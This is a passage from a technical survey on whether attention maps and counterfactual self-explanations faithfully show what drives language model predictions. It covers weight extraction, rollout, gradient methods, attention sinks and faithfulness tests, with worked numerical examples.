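The overshoot is how much further an edit goes than the smallest one that works, where 1 is the distance between the two most different cases in the dataset. When o3 could choose any edit to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it picked the largest house available (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. When it had to make the smallest edit, it usually changed too little. Changing too little is the more dangerous failure, because a doctor who hears that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction may act on that, even though it may be false.

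The researchers ruled out two possible causes of the failed edits. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the edits that had failed on the income data also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so an unstable decision boundary was not the cause. An inability to compare distances was not the cause either, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. In 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers. It wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

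Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that each model's own classification would reverse. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results with the plain prompt, the larger of two related models also had the higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

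Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, however, saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this discrepancy. A model can reverse its classification of a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", which takes a good command of language but no precise information about its own decision threshold. It does need that information to find the age at which its income prediction changes. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text stayed to the original, but they couldn't check whether a smaller edit would also have changed the prediction.

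They also compared prompts. One asked the model to identify the words that had determined its answer and then change only those. This prompt produced smaller edits, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. A reader comparing the edits by eye would probably still have preferred this prompt.

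## Extracting attention and turning it into a map

For a patient description of 200 tokens, the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B produce about 20 million attention weights. To turn these into one coloured page, the evaluator has to decide which output token to explain, how to combine heads and layers, how to group tokens and how to scale the colours. Different decisions can lead to quite different maps from the same run of the model.

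### Getting the weights out

The evaluator first runs the model with a setting that tells the software to return its attention weights. This often fails because much current software uses a faster method introduced by *FlashAttention* (2022). A standard implementation writes the whole table of attention scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads them back to multiply them by the value vectors. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks and keeps only the final product, so the model's output is the same but there are no stored weights to return.

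One solution is to switch to a slower implementation that stores the attention weights. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the full tables of Llama 3.1 8B would fill about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly twice the memory the model itself needs. Another solution is to save the token vectors and recompute only the weights that the map requires. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry did this for the same model in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), and it took less than half the time of an ordinary run over the text. If the map explains a single output token and the recipe uses only that token's weights, the evaluator needs about 4 million weights instead of 16 billion.

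*OrigaMI* (2026) describes a modified version of FlashAttention that, as it runs, exports only the attention weights above a chosen threshold. This is fine for finding strong links but riskier for a map that adds up many weak ones. A head that spreads half its attention evenly over 4,000 tokens gives each about 0.0001, so a threshold could remove all of those weights.

Several tools display the weights once the evaluator has them. The best known is BertViz. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) explains that it can show all heads and layers on one screen or the individual neurons behind one pattern. exBERT adds a search for similar tokens in a collection of texts. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a newer open-source tool, shows which word the vector at each position and layer would decode to, and includes a flow diagram of how information reaches the prediction. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) also lists Transformer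 Explainer and LLM Visualization, which show a transformer's calculations step by step. Transformer Explainer uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so it is useful for learning how attention works but not for examining a current medical model.

### Choosing the output token and grouping the input

A model predicts each token from the position before it. If a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model writes "yes", the attention weights that helped produce "yes" are those at the colon. The weights at "yes" helped produce the token after it. An off-by-one error is easy to make here and hard to spot, because the resulting map will look normal.

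When an answer has several tokens, their attention weights have to be combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average the weights over the tokens of the answer, then add them over the tokens of each source, which can be a word, a sentence or a paragraph. Adding favours long sources. For example, a 20-token sentence with a weight of 0.01 per token scores 0.20, while a two-token phrase with 0.05 per token scores 0.10. Averaging within each source would reverse that order. Neither method is wrong, but a reader should know whether a sentence is dark on the map because its tokens have high weights or because it has many tokens.

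If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer token may draw mostly on that reasoning and little on the original question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also treat the reasoning sentences as sources. A map that covers only the patient's description would leave out the reasoning.

### Combining heads and layers

The simplest map shows one head, which assumes that only that head matters. Averaging over heads assumes that they all matter equally. Showing only the last layer assumes that each position still represents its original token, although every earlier layer has mixed in information from other positions.

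*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to follow the information back to the input. It also takes account of the *residual connection*: a transformer adds the result of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Abnar and Zuidema give the two parts equal weight. With A for a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I for the identity table, in which each token gives all its weight to itself, the adjusted table is

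Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Rollout multiplies the adjusted tables of all layers together, which adds up the contributions of every path from an input token to the position being explained.

Suppose a model has two layers and its input has two tokens. The second token attends to the first with a weight of 0.6 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two, and to itself with the remaining weight. The first token can attend only to itself. The adjustment halves the second token's weights on the first to 0.3 and 0.1. Information from the first token can then reach the second token's final vector in two ways. It can stay at the first token in layer one and move to the second in layer two, which contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, or it can move in layer one and stay at the second token in layer two, which contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The first token's score is the sum, 0.37.

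| Recipe | First token's score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.20 | Positions still stand for their own tokens |
| Average of both layers | 0.40 | All layers matter equally |
| Rollout with equal residual weight | 0.37 | Half of each new vector comes from attention, and layers combine by simple multiplication |
| Rollout without the residual connection | 0.68 | The whole of each new vector comes from attention |

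For the same model, the first token can appear as a minor influence or the main one, depending on how the map is computed. Giving the residual connection and the attention output equal weight is only a convention. In a real model, their relative sizes vary by token and layer.

Rollout is biased towards the first tokens in models that generate text. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If the second token gave the first a weight of 0.2 in each of 32 layers, rollout would score the first token at 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97. Abnar and Zuidema developed the method on models in which every token can attend to every other, and they warned that text generators would show this bias unless the evaluator corrected for how many tokens each position can attend to.

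Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) also point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same map whichever answer the evaluator wants to explain, and can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's own examples, their model had to predict whether the verb after "the article on NNP large systems" would be singular or plural (NNP stands for a name). Rollout gave fairly high weight to both "article", the subject, and "systems", a plural noun that could only push the model towards the wrong answer.

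### Taking the value vectors into account

An attention weight scales a token's value vector, so a token with a large weight still adds little to the head's output if its vector is very short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore score each token by ‖αf(x)‖, the attention weight α multiplied by the length of f(x), where f(x) is the value vector after the head's output transformation.

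Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a punctuation mark, 0.2 to "68" and 0.1 to "the", and their vectors have lengths of 0.5, 4 and 1. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives scores of 0.35, 0.80 and 0.10. The punctuation mark has the largest weight, but "68" contributes more than twice as much.

Something like this happens in BERT, an older language model from Google. Earlier studies had found that its heads give large weights to full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia and found that these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator, the weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter when it received more attention. BERT also shortened the vectors of common words, but its attention weights were almost unrelated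 to how common a word was.

However, a vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector can also change the token's representation without affecting the answer.

### Weighting by gradients

To connect the map with a particular answer, some methods use gradients. A gradient here states how much the answer's score would rise or fall if one attention weight increased slightly. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over heads:

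Ā = averageₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺)

Here ∇A is the table of gradients, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. The method starts with a relevance table R equal to the identity and adds Ā × R to it at each layer, so it follows information through the layers as rollout does.

The method sets negative products to zero before averaging, so evidence against an answer disappears from the map. Suppose two heads give "68" weights of 0.6 and 0.2. For the answer "heart disease", the gradients are −1 and 2, so the products are −0.6 and 0.4. The method replaces the first with zero, which makes the average 0.2, and "68" appears as evidence for heart disease. Without that step, the average would be −0.1. If the gradients for "no heart disease" are the exact opposite, "68" scores 0.3 for that answer. If the model answers "heart disease", an evaluator who draws only the map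 for that answer would see "68" highlighted and might not guess that, on balance, it counted against the answer. Drawing a map for each possible answer would show that "68" scores higher for "no heart disease".

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduced a version for text generators called *Grad-ELLM*. For each layer, it calculates how the score of the next token would respond to a change in each number of the attention output, and uses these gradients to weight the numbers in each input token's value vector. If w is the list of gradients, v the value vector of token i and λ the token's weight, the token's score is

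H = max(0, λᵢ × (w · vᵢ))

This accounts for the value vector's direction as well as its length. The method then combines the scores across selected layers.

Huang and Chan thought that softmax made the attention weights too uneven, so they instead computed the weight λ by rescaling the query-key scores to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax would turn into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 1, 0.5 and 0. The resulting map is smoother, but it no longer shows the attention weights that the model used.

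Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on a Llama and a Mistral model. When they removed highly scored words, Grad-ELLM had the best average result of the nine methods on both models, although its lead on Mistral was tiny (0.520 against 0.517). When they kept those words and removed others, it did slightly worse than raw attention from the last layer on both models. The extra calculation may therefore help find all the evidence that matters, but there is little sign that it helps find a small set of words sufficient for the answer.

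### Consistency across layers

Gradients require an extra pass backwards through the model, which takes time and memory. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, avoid this with the *Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score*, or MACS. It uses only the attention weights from the position that is about to produce the next token. For each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives to an input token. It multiplies that by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so that one layer with no attention doesn't reduce the score to zero, and then multiplies the results for all layers. (Attention to words that the model has already written goes in equal parts to all the input tokens.)

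The multiplication favors tokens that receive steady attention across layers. A token with a weight of 0.4 in each of two layers scores 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27. A token with 0.8 in one layer and 0 in the other has the same average weight but scores only 0.84 × 0.20 = 0.17. MACS therefore relies on the assumption that a token matters if the model keeps attending to its position. If one layer picks up a fact from a token and passes it on, that token would get a low score even if the fact decided the prediction.

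Lan and colleagues tested MACS on 350 reading questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. They measured how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, MACS scored 0.60 and rollout scored 0.15, barely better than the 0.11 for random scores. AttnLRP, a more complex method that traces relevance backwards through the model, scored 0.57. MACS slowed text generation by 23%, while rollout slowed it by 59% and ran out of memory on long inputs.

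Taking the largest weight across heads instead of the average contributed little to this lead, since MACS would still have scored 0.57 with the average. Rollout's pull towards the first tokens is a likely cause of the rest. The score also overstates the performance of every method that produces a new map at each step, because Lan and colleagues used the step at which the map ranked the correct answer best, and an evaluator can't choose that step without knowing where the evidence is. In nearly 98% of cases, the best step for MACS came before the model began to write the answer.

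### Attention sinks

In a raw attention map of a current model, the darkest token will probably be the first, which is often just a marker that opens the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give this token at least 80% of their attention on average. Such heads made up 46% of the total in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

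Such a token is an *attention sink*. A common explanation, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the head puts its weight where it affects the output least. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends strongly to an apostrophe if one has just appeared, and otherwise to the opening marker. A dark first token on that head's map means roughly that the head is inactive.

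Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop a deep model from blending its tokens too much. Removing the marker is therefore a poor remedy. In small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink but also ruined the predictions. In models trained without a fixed marker, whatever token came first became the sink. If a prompt to such a model begins with "Patient", that word will be dark on the map whatever the question is.

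The evaluator can leave the sink out of the map and rescale the remaining weights, but the result depends on whether she does this before or after averaging the heads. Suppose an idle head gives 0.97 of its attention to the marker, 0.02 to "the" and 0.01 to "68", and an active head gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. If she averages the heads and then drops the marker, "68" gets 87% of the remaining attention. If she drops the marker and rescales each head before averaging, "68" gets only 61%, because the idle head's remaining 0.03 then counts as much as the active head's remaining 0.90.

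Dropping the first token also doesn't remove every sink. Su and colleagues list other sinks, including separators, punctuation and words with little meaning in text models, and empty background areas in models that process images. Some newer designs weaken sinks by adding gates that let a head reduce its output directly. A correction that suits one model may therefore be unnecessary for another.

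### Mixed positions

A sink is easy to spot, but it is harder to see when a word on the map no longer corresponds to what the model was attending to. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "68" may also contain information about the chest pain, the patient's sex and the question, so a high weight on that position could be due to any of them.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout, which traces attention back to the input, in a small six-layer model with a simple grammatical task, predicting whether a verb would be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the ranking of the words by these changes with their ranking by attention weight. The rank correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Rollout up to the last layer reached 0.71. It helped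 far less in a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where they compared the weights with gradients instead. There, rollout reached 0.13 and raw attention 0.09.

### Colours and convenient heads

Even sound scores can produce a misleading map. Many maps stretch the colours so that the lowest score is white and the highest is fully dark. Weights of 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049 then become 1, 0.5 and 0, so three tokens with nearly equal weights appear to have strong, moderate and no influence. In one illustration, Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide each head's weights by that head's maximum. This makes the pattern within each head easy to see, but a head whose largest weight is 0.02 looks as strongly focused as one whose largest weight is 0.9. Huang and Chan mark the top 10% of tokens in their examples, so a tenth of the tokens are marked even if none scores much higher than the rest.

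Long prompts add another problem, because the scores of many pale tokens can add up to more than those of a few dark ones. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a model find a password in a long irrelevant text. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, the best existing method they tried on a Mistral model gave only 5.6% of its total score to the relevant parts. But those parts made up 0.72% of the prompt, so an average relevant token still scored about eight times as high as an average irrelevant one. The method would look successful on a coloured page, although 94% of the score went to irrelevant tokens. It helps to print the scores, use one scale for all the maps in a comparison, and state the highlighted words' share of the total score.

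An easy mistake is to look through the heads and show the one that makes sense. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head attended to 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. The first head may well have helped the model answer, but a search through enough heads will nearly always find one that looks plausible. If each of 1,024 heads put its largest weight on a random token in a text of 200, the chance that at least one would pick out a given token is over 99%. Selecting a head because it highlights the right evidence therefore produces a map that reflects the evaluator's expectations. To avoid this, she can choose the head before looking at the case, or use other examples to learn how much weight to give each head.

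## Testing whether an attention map shows what drove the answer

An evaluator can test an attention map by changing either the model's attention weights or the text that the map highlights, then checking the effect on the answer. Three groups of researchers changed the weights in 2019 and drew different conclusions.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied a design that was common before transformers became standard. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from that average. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so the evaluator doesn't have to combine heads or layers.

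If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, and with how much the prediction changed when they left out each word in turn. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two measures put a little over two thirds of the pairs of words in the same order (chance would give half). On posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation was only about 0.1. Gradients and leaving words out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

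For many texts in all their datasets, Jain and Wallace found attention weights very unlike the original ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. If the weights show what drove the prediction, such different weights should change it. In one negative review, the model gave the most attention to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. With another set of weights that favoured "was", the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the prediction by 0.006.

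This is less surprising given that the prediction depends on a weighted average, and many sets of weights have the same average. Suppose the vectors at "waste", "was" and "kid" would on their own give log-odds of −6, −4.6 and −2. Weights of 0.65, 0 and 0.35 give −4.6, and so does putting all the weight on "was". Both correspond to a probability of 0.01. The reviews averaged 179 words, so a great many combinations of weights could give the same prediction.

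The LSTM processes the whole review before it produces the vector at "was", so that vector can contain information about "waste" and support a negative prediction. The later layers of a transformer mix positions in the same way. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Among the LSTMs, the one that detected diabetes in hospital discharge notes was an exception. When it had found diabetes, moving its attention elsewhere did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are enough to identify the condition.

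Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their main models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with one attention layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither zeroing the highest sentence weight nor zeroing a random one changed the decision. Redundancy could partly explain this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. When only one of the two changes affected the decision, it was usually zeroing the highest weight, so the weights did carry some information.

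Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradients instead often changed the decision with fewer removals. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, gradients needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Their test was also fairly easy for attention, because it covered only the vectors that enter the attention layer, not the original words.

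Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, after training, so no actual model would have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of LSTM.

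The simplest test gave every word equal weight. On two news tasks this hardly affected the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. It went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The model didn't need attention for these tasks, so they can't show whether attention explains its answers. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. For notes without a diabetes diagnosis, this alone made the weights vary a good deal between copies, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

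In the third test, the researchers built one model's attention weights into a much simpler model, which processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they wouldn't help the simpler model. In the fourth, the researchers trained an *adversary*, a complete model that had to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores with weights from different sources, including the adversary.

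| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. If a doctor highlighted "insulin" in the notes, that would presumably help the simple model too, but we would learn nothing about the LSTM from her highlighting.

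The adversary is more direct evidence about faithfulness, and it partly supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, one adversary's predictions differed from the original's by an average of only 0.022, while its attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Such models were harder to find than alternative attention weights for a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants one true account of a prediction from attention. They conclude, more narrowly than their title suggests, that attention can offer an explanation without offering the only one, and that researchers need to test how good it is for their model and task.

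### Raising attention in text generators

None of those models was a modern language model with hundreds of attention heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in four small language models (GPT-2, Meta's OPT-1.3B, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters). They suspected that function words (in their usage, articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model carry information across a sentence. If so, more attention to these words might improve the model's use of context.

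They added a constant to the attention score of every function word before the softmax step, in all heads and layers. With the largest constant, 2, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no reliable improvement at any distance. OPT gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so its net effect was about zero. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs with different random seeds.

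Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than driving it, but their experiment is weak evidence for that. They tested whether raising a few attention weights improved the outcome, but there is no reason to expect improvement if the model had already learned suitable weights in training. If attention had no influence, the outcome should have hardly changed, yet in OPT it changed in both directions. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", their word elsewhere for the decline of attention with distance, and don't clearly explain how they measured it here.

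The size of the attention change is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before softmax rescales the weights. If function words started with 30% of a head's attention, they should have ended up with about 76%, far more than a rise of 16% to 24%. The researchers checked the change only at a distance of five tokens, so nobody knows how much attention moved at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they report no benefit. All four models were base models, without training to follow instructions, and the largest had 3.2 billion parameters.

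A second experiment tested whether models could pick the right name out of four invented facts. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the right name above all three wrong ones in 84% of trials, and the smaller Llama did so in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this as the opposite of what one would expect from attention. But OPT's attention also declines more slowly with distance, by 82% at 80 tokens compared with Llama's 90%, so the model that kept more of its attention also did better. The results within each model support their case more strongly, because both models did much better at 80 tokens than at 10 even though attention falls over that range. However, the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

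Their most useful result may be that, in GPT-2, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions 80 tokens later only about a quarter as much as inserting random words did. A new comma gives the model another position where it can gather information, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only draws more of the information already there. This fits the earlier point that an attention weight means little without the value vector it multiplies.

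### Removing and keeping the highlighted words

An evaluator can also leave the weights alone and change the text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed two measures of whether a model had used the words that a method highlights. (Jain and Wallace both worked on it.) *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when the evaluator removes the highlighted words. *Sufficiency* is the fall when she keeps only those words. With m for the probability of the original answer, x for the full text and r for the highlighted words, they are

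comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives heart disease a probability of 0.90, and the map highlights "68" and "chest pain". Without these words the probability is 0.50, and with nothing else it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, because a faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Some later versions turn sufficiency round so that higher is better, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.)

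The two measures can disagree for good reason. If the patient's heart tracing would lead the model to the same answer, removing the age and the chest pain might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then be just 0.02, even though the highlighted words are enough for the answer by themselves. The low score means that the map has left out other evidence, but the model may still have used what the map shows.

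A map that highlights everything gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the highlighted text leaves nothing. The scores mean little unless the evaluator knows how much text the method highlighted and how well other selections of the same size would score. Deleting words may also confuse the model, whichever words they are. Both problems also arise with images, where evaluators cover part of an X-ray instead of deleting words.

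### Comparing the map with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address this by comparing the highlighted words with random sets of the same size. They keep the chosen words, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the model's confidence remains:

retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s(x) is the score of the model's answer on the full text, s(r) is its score with only the chosen words kept, and s(∅) is its score on an empty input. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The probability is 0.72 with only those two words and 0.50 with an empty input, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

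They then do the same with 50 random sets. If the highlighted words beat 46 of them, the *win rate* is 92%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as strong faithfulness. Their own formula for the p-value is more cautious. It adds one to the number of random sets that did at least as well, and divides by the number of sets plus one:

p = (1 + 4)/(50 + 1) ≈ 0.10

A random choice would do this well about one time in ten. To get below the usual 0.05 threshold, attention would have to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets. That may be impossible for such a short phrase, because five words form only ten pairs and some of the random draws will be the highlighted pair itself. One sentence can't show much in this test. An average over the 500 texts used for each dataset is far more informative, and an average of about 50% means the map does no better than chance.

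The researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and kept the top 20% of tokens each time. They averaged attention over all heads and layers, including attention sinks. They changed the rest of the text in two ways, by deleting it and by replacing it with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away the answer. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

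| Model and task | Rest of text deleted | Rest of text replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, long film reviews | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, long film reviews | 44.0% | 38.3% |

In the first row, attention falls from one of the best results in the study to worse than random when text is replaced instead of deleted, although the model, the task and the method of drawing the map are the same. Gradients hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). An evaluator who only deleted text would have judged the two about equally good and missed the large advantage gradients have when text is replaced.

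It isn't clear which figure for attention is more accurate. Deletion leaves a few disconnected words, which the model may handle strangely. Replacement keeps the text at a natural length, but the inserted words can add evidence of their own, especially when the task is to compare two sentences. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as a sign of uncertainty. Such a large gap is unusual, though. Across all 28 combinations of model and English dataset, attention's average win rate was 64% with deletion and 62% with replacement.

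Attention did better than gradients overall. With deletion, its win rate was higher in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the average for gradients was 55%. Attention was worse than random in four combinations and gradients in 14. On some short reviews, gradients picked out the opening "a" and missed adjectives such as "gorgeous". (Basu and Chakraborty advise using gradients to explain topic classification, which is hard to square with their own deletion results. Attention had the higher win rate there for six of the seven models.)

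The wording of the prompt also mattered. On short film reviews, GPT-2's win rate for attention was 73% with one prompt and 43% with another. With both prompts, the predictions that the maps were meant to explain were little better than guesses. GPT-2 classified 52% of the reviews correctly with the first prompt and 59% with the second, when guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also checked whether maps that agreed with human-marked evidence were more faithful by this test. On the sentence-pair task, the correlation between agreement and faithfulness was at most 0.04 in each of three models. The true correlation may be stronger, because the win rate for a single short text is imprecise, which weakens any measured correlation with it. Still, the result does not support the habit of judging a map by whether it highlights sensible words.

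### Keeping the same amount of text

Random sets of equal size work well as a baseline when a map only selects words. Many methods instead give each word a score, and some metrics use that score as the probability of keeping the word. These metrics keep more text for methods with generally high scores, which makes those methods look better. When Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB reviews with the original version of one such metric, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and attention from the last layer got 0.052. The metric had kept an average of about 80 words per review with the random scores and 17 with attention.

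They fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which keeps half the words on average. Another gives them 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which keeps an eighth. To keep 30% in both cases, the evaluator squares the first set, giving 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. She takes the square root of the second, giving 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each method's ranking of the words stays the same. The evaluator repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and summarises the results as the area under a curve.

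With this control, attention did better than random scores on the same reviews (0.603 versus 0.551). The table shows averages over five datasets, and higher is better in both columns.

| | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention | 0.493 | 0.768 |
| Llama, random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 |
| Mistral, attention | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Mistral, random scores | 0.365 | 0.499 |

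Attention helps find words that preserve the answer when kept, but removing the words it ranks highly harms the prediction about as much as removing random ones. Attention may miss part of the evidence, as in the example of the patient whose heart tracing supports the same diagnosis.

Huang and Chan also found that the methods they tested, including attention, beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. This is a problem because people use attention maps to find a handful of important words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context to do the task. The test may also be part of the cause, since even the top word in the first example above has only a 64% chance of remaining when 30% of the text is kept. Basu and Chakraborty, who always kept the top words, found an advantage for attention with only a fifth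 of the text.

### Learning which heads to trust

Most of these tests gave every head the same importance or looked at a single layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead used the results of removing text to learn how much each head's attention is worth. Their method, AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), gives each head h a coefficient θ. The score of a source i, which can be a word or a sentence, is the sum of the attention it receives from all heads, each multiplied by its coefficient:

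scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(i)

Suppose one head gives "68" a weight of 0.6 and "chest" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. A plain average rates the two words about equally, at 0.35 and 0.30. Now suppose training gives the first head a coefficient of 2, because it predicts the effect of removing words well, and the second a coefficient of 0.2, because it hardly predicts that effect. The weighted sums are then 1.22 for "68" and 0.30 for "chest".

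To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 example texts. In each run, they hid about half of the tokens at random by blocking attention to them, and recorded the probability that the model would still give its original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens tracked that probability as closely as possible. These runs, about 64,000 in total, are needed only once. To explain a new answer, the evaluator just reads the attention weights and applies the coefficients.

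They used two metrics to test the scores on new texts. The *top-k drop* is how much the answer's log probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the drop is ln(0.60/0.15) ≈ 1.39. This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale with a fixed number of sources, so a method can't improve its result by highlighting more of them.

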